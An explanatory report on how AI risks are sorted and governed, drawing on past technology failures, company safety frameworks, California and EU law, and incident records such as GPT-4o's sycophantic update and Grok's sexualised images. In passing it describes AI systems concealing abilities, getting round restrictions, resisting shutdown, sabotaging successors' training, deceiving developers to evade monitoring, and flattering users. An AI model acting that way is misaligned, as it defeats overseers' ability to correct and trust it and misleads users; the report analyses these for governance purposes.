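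The flood showed that defences do not always fail independently. If three generators each fail to start in one emergency out of 100, and their failures are independent, all three fail together in one emergency out of a million. But if one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables all three, they fail together in about one emergency out of 1,000, however reliable each generator is otherwise.

By 2011 the world's power reactors had accumulated about 14,500 years of operation. At the study's estimated rate of one meltdown in 20,000 years of operation, about 0.7 meltdowns would be expected in that time, but at least five reactors had melted down. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the study covered American designs and one of the five was the very different Soviet reactor at Chernobyl. Still, it shows that a careful estimate for one design and site can badly mislead people who apply it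 to others.

### Asbestos and ozone: slow harm and long warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects histories in which authorities mostly acted late. Its chapter *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who warned in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A French inspector reported some 50 deaths in 1906, and by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British government study of 363 workers found lung disease in a quarter of them, and in two thirds of those employed for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, 33 years after Deane's warning, but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. A ban came about a century after her warning.

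Asbestos causes a cancer called mesothelioma, which appears on average 40 years after first exposure to the dust. Because factories gradually became cleaner, manufacturers could reply that workers now falling ill had been exposed to the higher dust levels of the past, and that current levels were safe. Nobody could test that claim for another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". AI developers could make the same reply about slow social harms, since a company may have replaced a chatbot several times before researchers finish studying its effects.

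Healthy survivors also made asbestos work look safer than it was. Workers at British plants pointed to the pensioners who came to the annual party as proof that the job was safe, which left out the colleagues who had died. According to a Dutch estimate, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims. Removing asbestos from buildings is possible but expensive, and mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, is normally fatal within a year.

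The response to ozone depletion was faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in aerosols and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from aerosols in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the first warning, and it has since ended almost 99% of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

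A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting gases and could develop substitutes, and ozone forms again naturally once the gases decline. Even so, scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover until around 2066. Farman, who led the team that discovered the Antarctic ozone loss, attributes the prospect of an end to the problem to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*.

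These histories are a poor guide to how often early warnings are right, because the agency mainly chose cases in which they were. For a second volume in 2013, researchers examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four really were false alarms. That supports taking warnings seriously, but the count may be too low, because people may have abandoned harmless products after a warning without doing the studies needed to clear them.

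### Learning from near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly cleared a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

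A report also has to contain the facts that matter. The day before the 2018 crash in Indonesia, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that was pushing the nose down. Their written report mentioned neither the most serious cockpit warning nor the step that had saved them, so the next crew took off without knowing about either.

Near misses can go unseen in a system with several layers of defence. Rasmussen observes that when one layer fails and the others hold, there is no visible effect, so staff trying to save money can let the layers decay without noticing. An industry that wants warning of a large accident therefore has to check each layer for failures.

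People can learn about large failures from small ones only if the two share causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that the company had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. Fewer falls and cuts are evidence that people are working carefully, but not that the level gauge on a tower of flammable liquid works.

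AI can also produce near misses, such as the July 2026 incident in which an agent under test attacked a real software project without doing lasting harm. These will be harder to collect than near misses in aviation if the AI system can hide them, since a cracked fuselage cannot change its behaviour during an inspection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced systems might conceal dangerous abilities or get round the restrictions on them.

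### The argument for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the history of technology to argue against restricting AI models. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to show that the cars were safe in easy conditions before trying harder ones. If AI enters consequential work at that pace, its early failures will be limited and people will have time to correct them.

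Deliberate misuse needs a separate argument, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They propose resilience, which means preparing society in advance to limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues call a similar approach adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen under-defended schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and give defenders the best AI tools. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

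They think restriction would be brittle. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equally scarce ingredient. The methods for building models are widely known, and new abilities soon reach cheaper and publicly available models. Governments would need increasingly intrusive powers to keep an ability scarce. If many products depended on a few approved models, one flaw would affect them all. A society that had relied on restriction would also have few other defenses when a model's weights leaked.

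The argument from leaks is strong, but it does not support waiting for the first case, because DNA screening and secure software must be in place before an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that defences against existing bioterrorism will work against attackers who use AI. That depends on how many attackers there are. If screening stops nine attempts in ten but AI increases the number of attempts tenfold, as many will get through as would have without either.

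Restriction and resilience can also support each other. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing a model before release can give defenders more time, and they admit that American governments have invested too little in resilience. A delay of a few months helps mainly if defenders use it to repair software.

### Whether AI moves too fast for the comparison

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Such surveys count occasional users, however. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, that use accounted for no more than 3.5% of all working hours. More recent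 evidence favours the forecasters. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that AI adoption in critical American infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks.

The forecasters disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about AI research itself. They expect AI systems to speed up the development of their successors within two to ten years, so that even steady, continuous progress becomes too fast for institutions to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved partway toward this view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation.

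Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically took six to ten years to write detailed safety rules for older industries. If publicly available models trail the best by at most a year, an ability that appeared today would be public for at least five years before a rule written at that pace took effect. American law partly avoided this delay by giving employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards and letting them choose how. This duty applies sooner than a detailed rule would, but it doesn't cover hazards that nobody has recognised yet.

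The choice of analogy can also determine the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI accidents to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons, because a country that runs its reactors carelessly suffers most of the damage itself and so has a reason to be careful. This reasoning fits a faulty AI system in a hospital, but not a pathogen or a self-copying program, which can cross borders. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, adds that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

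History shows that people don't always act on a clear warning. For example, the regulator expected 15 more 737 MAX crashes and still let the plane fly. History also shows which conditions helped, such as being able to withdraw a product with a single decision. We can't use it to estimate the probability of an AI disaster, because nobody knows which past technologies resemble AI closely enough to count. We also can't use it to show that people usually recover from their first failure with a dangerous technology, because nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone.

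## How companies and governments sort the risks

Nobody can work out the odds of an AI disaster from history, so companies and governments have had to judge which harms to prevent in advance. Their policies and laws show which harms they chose and, in a few cases, why.

### OpenAI's five criteria

The most explicit rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI tracks an ability, which means setting capability thresholds and preparing safeguards for the day a model crosses one, only if the risk meets five criteria:

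- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the ability closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: with the tools of 2021, the same people could not have brought about the outcome at that scale or cost.
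- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

Three areas met all five: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research.

Because the last criterion uses "or", a harm can meet it by being either immediate or irreparable, and only a harm that is both slow and repairable fails it. If an attack shut down a country's payment system for a week, people would feel it at once, even if engineers later restored everything. A new virus that killed people years after infecting them would act slowly, but by the time doctors recognised it they might have no way to save the infected. In both cases, a response that began only after the harm was detected would come too late.

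This test excludes little on its own, since a fatal car crash is both instantaneous and irremediable. The severity threshold excludes most of the harms that pass it. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, well below the threshold. The deaths from Vioxx would have easily exceeded it, although they built up over five years and across many separate patients. OpenAI does not specify whether one event must cause all the deaths, or over what period it would count them.

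OpenAI counts a known weapon as a "net new" risk if a model makes it available to people who couldn't produce it before. Trained specialists could already grow dangerous pathogens in 2021, so the new risk is a model that lets a novice do it. The fixed 2021 baseline also matters, because if testers compared each model only with the previous year's, every step might look small while the total change became very large.

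OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, helped shape the criteria. Meta limited its policy to outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, quantified severity, and made "measurable" a separate criterion. Meta's milder version of that requirement was that testers should be able to simulate a scenario leading to the outcome.

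### Dangers without a test

The new criterion excludes some harms that nobody could reverse. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, although a nuclear explosion could kill thousands of people at once. It reasoned that nobody can fully study the subject without classified information, and that bomb-makers face physical barriers such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. It also set no threshold for autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself, acquires resources and resists being shut down, because it had not yet fully worked out how this would lead to severe harm. Nobody could withdraw such a system with one decision, the way OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to ChatGPT.

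OpenAI calls these areas "research categories". It develops tests and threat models for them and may promote them later.

Requiring a risk to be measurable makes some sense, because a company can't apply a threshold if it can't tell whether a model has crossed it, and a meaningless test may give false comfort. But whether testers can measure a danger depends on the state of testing and is little guide to how bad the danger is. It would be more reasonable to let measurability decide how a company guards against a risk than whether it does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with new laws, reports a fallback of this kind. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold, such as the one for biological weapons, because it could not rule this out. However, this fallback only helps with risks for which a threshold exists.

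### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of the framework, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. A model reached the Critical threshold if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the category, stating that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles these risks through rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. This approach relies mainly on detecting misuse and responding to it, with some rules of use added.

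OpenAI did not explain which criterion persuasion fails. The most likely one is severity, because the company refers to its definition of severe harm when discussing persuasion, and manipulating an election does not usually cause thousands of deaths. Measurability may also have counted, since it is hard to test on volunteers whether a model could change a country's politics.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the decision unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society should deal with ordinary persuasion but argues that no society-wide response could cope with a model at the old Critical level. He is right about that, because a model able to persuade almost anyone could also persuade the people in charge of the response. His argument doesn't show that such a model is likely. Still, OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons,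 which would have committed it to little more than continued study.

### When the safeguards must be ready

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area of risk it tracks. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, for instance by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It is rated Critical if it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

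When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect its weights during development and have working safeguards against misuse before release. This timing makes sense if the danger comes from outside users, who can't misuse a model until they have access to it. The exception is a model that is High for cyberattack, which also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

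OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. These safeguards must withstand malicious insiders and the model itself. OpenAI lists its own infrastructure as a possible target of a model with Critical hacking ability, and in that case the first harm would come before any release decision. The company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

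In 2025 OpenAI had not specified them, but said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the document as its models approached or reached these thresholds. The next month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated Critical, for cyberattack. A rule that takes effect only when a danger first appears can therefore come too late, even for the people writing the rules.

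OpenAI's thresholds for AI research show how much the choice of warning sign matters. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it is a research agent better than any human scientist, or if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, a company relying on that sign alone would have built about three new generations before it had to stop. The High threshold gives earlier notice. A model reaches it by helping every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and OpenAI says that by then it must have made significant progress on safety research and security.

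Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for automated research at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic will also act if it expects such a doubling. That could let it act earlier, though it depends on someone being willing to make the forecast.

### Three companies, three lists

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google last revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026, when it published version 3.1. The table compares these two policies with OpenAI's 2025 framework. OpenAI is rewriting that framework but still bases its thresholds on it.

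| Risk | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Threshold, plus a lower one for lesser harms | One threshold for known weapons, another for new ones |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Threshold | No threshold |
| Cyberattack | High and Critical thresholds | Threshold | No threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | High and Critical thresholds | Threshold | Threshold |
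| AI that works against its developer | Research category | Lower threshold, for stealth and awareness of its situation | Threshold |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Usage rules and monitoring | Threshold | No threshold |

Only two rows have a threshold in every column. Where a company has no threshold for a risk, no test result under its policy obliges it to hold a model back because of that risk. Anthropic leaves such risks to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and Google leaves them to its general responsibility practices. None of the three companies has a threshold for fraud, bad advice, emotional dependence or lost jobs. They leave these everyday and slow harms to usage rules, monitoring and research.

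As the row on manipulation shows, Google tests models for this harm before release, while OpenAI watches for it afterward. The difference probably comes from how much each company trusts tests done before release. It can't come from the harm itself, because the two companies sell similar products to similar customers.

Anthropic comes closest to using reversibility itself as the criterion. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic is mainly concerned with systems inside AI companies that could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe. It adds that irreversible sabotage will generally be sabotage that nobody noticed. Staff who discover the tampering can retrain the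 successor, so whether the harm is reversible depends on how quickly they notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models separately. It judges that the company's precautions would probably stop both kinds in internal use when the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts.

Anthropic also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold instead of meeting a fixed test score, because nobody can yet describe the right tests in detail. This avoids OpenAI's problem with dangers that testers can't measure. But Anthropic admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a strong argument.

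Each policy also lets the company relax its commitments if competitors are less careful. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not build adequate safeguards in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

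OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google may take into account that similar models are already public with few safeguards, in which case its own release adds little risk. Each argument can be correct for the company that makes it, but together they mean that one careless release can lower the standard for every company. When a harm must be prevented before the first case, prevention is then only as good as the least careful developer, which is the strongest reason for setting the limit in law.

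### Where the law draws the line

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

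These figures are far below OpenAI's. An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would fall below the Preparedness Framework's severity threshold. This is one reason OpenAI has a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic also keeps the statutory definition out of its scaling policy, where "catastrophic" refers to harms such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

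SB 53 does not forbid the release of a model that poses such a risk, but it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The shorter deadline is necessary because a fast-growing harm could be many times larger after 15 days.

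Most of the incidents that developers must report involve harm that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reporting this deception could reveal a danger before it causes harm. The law is much weaker on stolen model weights, because it requires developers to report a theft only if it results in death or injury. Nobody can recall copied weights, and the theft might have happened months before this rule required the developer to report it.

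The European Union's rules are stricter here. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a deadline for each kind of serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
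| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company has five times as long to report a death as a power failure. These deadlines match the value of a quick response more closely than the severity of the harm. A fast report cannot help the person who has died, but a disruption can spread from one network to the next while officials wait. The longer deadline for deaths would be a poor choice if the same fault in a model were about to kill someone else.

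The AI Act also defines the danger more broadly, with no minimum number of deaths. A "systemic risk" comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely, and significantly affects the European market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code names four such risks for every signatory to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

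The law therefore requires OpenAI to assess manipulation again, a year after the company removed persuasion from its own framework. In its compliance document, OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and its tier for the risk as subject to change. It still considers monitoring after release better than testing before it, and so far the law has hardly changed how the company classifies this harm.

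California's "single incident" requirement picks out harms that are complete before anyone can respond, but it misses harms that accumulate. A hundred fraud schemes can together do $1 billion of damage without any one of them coming near the threshold. Asbestos would not have qualified either, because no single exposure killed 50 people. The law also does not define how far one incident extends. If a flaw in a widely used model caused one death in each of 60 hospitals, lawyers could argue that this was one incident or sixty.

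Laws on fraud, product liability and workplace safety apply to many harms that accumulate. A risk can be large even if it falls below a threshold based only on single events.

### Four responses for four situations

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the November 2026 report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report treats accumulating harms separately. It sorts risk situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency is greater when harm is already frequent, when it spreads fast and when there is little time to intervene. The consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether people can reverse it.

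The table shows the four recommended responses with an example of each.

| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Rapid response: a faked video falsely announces that a candidate has left Ireland's 2025 presidential election | Safeguards before deployment: a model could help someone design a pathogen |
| Less urgent | Routine management: a coding tool deletes a company's database, and the company has a backup | Long-term monitoring: pupils who practise mathematics with a chatbot that gives answers do worse once they lose it |

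Without the backup, the deletion would be permanent and might ruin the company, so risks have to be sorted by situation rather than by type. Qiao and colleagues also say that the sorting can change over time. A danger may become more urgent as an ability spreads, and better safeguards may allow another to be managed routinely again.

Qiao and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for either dimension, and their definition of urgency is ambiguous for some harms. An engineered pandemic would spread fast and leave little time to act, but it has never happened, and the definition also counts how often a harm already occurs. An official who gave frequency the most weight could conclude that the risk needs only long-term monitoring. Qiao and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they want safeguards before deployment when the matter is urgent and the consequences may be widespread and hard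 to reverse. They also ask for particular caution over advances that could lead to superintelligence. Their scheme would be safer if urgency depended only on how much time people would have to act once the harm began.

The scheme also differs from OpenAI's criteria in how it treats slow, irreversible harms. The "or" in OpenAI's criteria allows them to be included, at least in principle, while Qiao and colleagues assign them to long-term monitoring, assuming there will be time to intervene. Asbestos is a counterexample, because by the time the deaths were easy to count, many more workers had already inhaled a fatal dose. Monitoring such a harm protects people only if somebody decides early which findings will lead to action. Qiao and colleagues suggest changes to training, support for people who change jobs, and new teaching arrangements, but they don't say how large an effect should prompt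 these measures.

Governments are also poorly equipped for several of these responses. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so in most of these countries, a government that chose to wait for the first incident might not hear about it. The share was also below 30% for the capacity to restrict what a deployed system may do.

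## Records of frequent harms and of slow ones

Because few governments collect reports of AI incidents, most figures on everyday harms come from the news. The most widely used source is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to Qiao and colleagues, it had about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The daily average rose from 7 to 13 and then to 19.

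### What the incident counts measure

The OECD calls an event an incident if AI led to actual harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could have. Its totals include both, so some records describe events that caused no harm. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, language models sort through about 1,000 AI-related events to find the incidents and hazards, and another model merges reports of the same event.

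The OECD's count leaves out harms that no news outlet covers. It may also count a scandal several times if it stays in the news, because the system is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as reports of a separate event. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older records, which makes it harder to compare 2024 with 2025.

In a talk on the monitor, OECD researchers reported that incidents had increased in number but remained a stable share of all AI-related news events. Journalists may have written more about AI while the amount of harm stayed the same, or people may have used AI more, so that the benefits and harms grew together. Telling these apart would require knowing how often people use AI. If reports doubled from 100 to 200 while uses grew from 1 million to 4 million, the risk per use would have halved. Barnett could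 calculate the risk of flying because airlines count their passengers, but nobody has a comparable count for AI.

A second collection, the crowd-sourced AI Incident Database, shows similar growth. Booth (2026) reports that its incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. The database also relies on media reports, so the two collections' agreement is weak confirmation.

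One record can cover a single wrongful arrest or a large number of images that hurt thousands of people. Slow harms fit the format worst. Two OECD records, *AI Adoption Leads to Significant Youth Job Losses in South Korea* (2025) and *AI Automation Drives Sharp Decline in Youth Employment in South Korea* (2026), describe one continuing trend. Each entered the monitor when South Korea's central bank published new findings.

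The counts are more useful for seeing which kinds of harm are getting attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the records into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. The counts can't show whether a particular response worked, because that requires a dated account of a single case.

### Five days of flattery

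OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff monitored users' feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation), and this quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

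OpenAI had missed several chances to catch the problem earlier. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its release process had no specific test for this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it after a small trial showed that users liked it. The trial was unlikely to reveal the fault, because flattery can itself make users like a model. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even without precise measurements.

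Nobody knows how many people acted on bad advice during those days. If someone quit a job or stopped taking medicine because ChatGPT praised the idea, restoring the old model did not undo that. But for most users the harm was small and stopped when the model changed.

### Images that nobody could recall

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X began letting users alter photos of real people with Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok's account to undress women and children in photos, and the account posted the results publicly. Requests surged on 31 December after Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million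 images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

Researchers have estimated how many of these were sexual. Conger and her colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and concluded that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 from an 11-day period. It counted men and children as well as women, and estimated that 65%, or about 3 million images, were sexualised. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2025) analysed 20,000 images from a period that began a few days earlier. In that sample, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. This means about 43% of the sample showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the 41% from Conger and her colleagues.

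The samples therefore give fairly similar estimates of the scale, but we cannot tell from them how many people had been undressed without their consent. The Center did not see the original photos or the requests, so its total includes invented people and pictures that were already revealing. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which corresponds to about 23,000 in total, or between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 allowing only for chance variation in the sample.

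X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). On 14 January it stopped Grok from undressing real people on X, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that Grok's separate app reportedly still did so. The first restriction came about ten days after the launch, while OpenAI had its first correction in place on the fourth day. At the Center's average of 270,000 sexualised images a day, a response as fast as OpenAI's would have prevented more than half of the images.

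A faster response would still have left the existing images in circulation, because no court can recall the copies that strangers have saved. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, and even when X had removed a post, anyone with the direct link could open the picture. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI that day. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she said that she had asked publicly and privately for images of herself to be taken down, and that the company had failed to do it. CyberScoop's *Undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI for Grok deepfakes* reports that victims in a class action filed on 23 January describe the risk that the pictures will surface later among people who can't tell whether they are real.

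Detect-and-respond suited OpenAI's case better because the update could harm users only while it was running, so restoring the old version stopped further harm. The harm from each Grok image was complete as soon as the image was public, and it often fell on someone who had never used Grok and so could not avoid it by closing an account. The companies also had different incentives to act quickly. The update affected OpenAI's own users, while X had a surge of traffic. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

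The misuse was also easy to foresee. Apps for undressing people in photos had existed for years, and a tester could have typed the same requests before the launch. Although the harm was frequent and no single image threatened society as a whole, it could not be repaired, because the victims could not get their privacy back. Testing would have taken little effort, so X should have prevented this harm before the first case.

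European law already required X to look for such risks. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission opened an investigation, which was still pending in December 2026.

The EU has since moved from response to prevention. A ban on AI systems that make such images took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers may not put an AI system on the market without adequate safeguards against producing them (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban came eleven months after the flood of images, much as the American drug laws followed deaths and injuries. The day after it took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported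 that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but regulators will probably find it easier to fine xAI than to identify the owner of an anonymous website.

### Fewer first jobs

It is hard even to establish that AI is causing a slow harm. In August 2026, the Bank of Korea published a study of whether AI was behind the decline in youth employment. According to Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns* (2026), the bank's economists used pension records and a national labour survey to compare June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, with June 2026. Over those four years, 15- to 29-year-olds lost 285,000 jobs, 268,000 of them (94%) in industries highly exposed to AI. Youth employment fell by 31.4% in information services and 16.6% in computer programming.

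IANS (2026) reports that people in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, 173,000 of them in the exposed industries. A general slump in those industries would probably have hurt older workers too. The economists also found that young people fared far worse where companies used AI to replace human tasks than where they used it to assist workers.

These patterns make it plausible that AI contributed, but they do not show how much. The exposed industries differ from the rest in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Companies in digital industries had hired heavily during the pandemic, so a count that begins in June 2022 may start from an unusual peak. South Korea also has fewer young people every year. The 94% figure depends partly on which industries the economists classed as exposed. If most young people already worked in those industries, most of any decline would occur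 there.

*AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리…4년간 26만개 감소* (홍, 2026), an article from a Korean news site, reports that besides AI, the bank's study pointed to the end of the pandemic hiring boom, a growing preference for experienced staff, and remote work, which gives beginners fewer chances to learn from colleagues. Oh Sam-il, who leads the bank's employment research team, said that AI was better understood as accelerating existing changes than as the main cause. *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality* (Jun, 2026) reports that two months later, along with AI, the bank also blamed inflexible labour rules and an economy driven by semiconductor manufacturing, which creates few regular jobs.

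### Better homework, worse exams

A randomised experiment can separate AI's effect from everything else that is changing. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. All then sat an exam without AI.

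Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hints scored 127% higher in practice than those without AI, and about the same in the exam. Students probably used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, and so did less of the thinking that the exam required.

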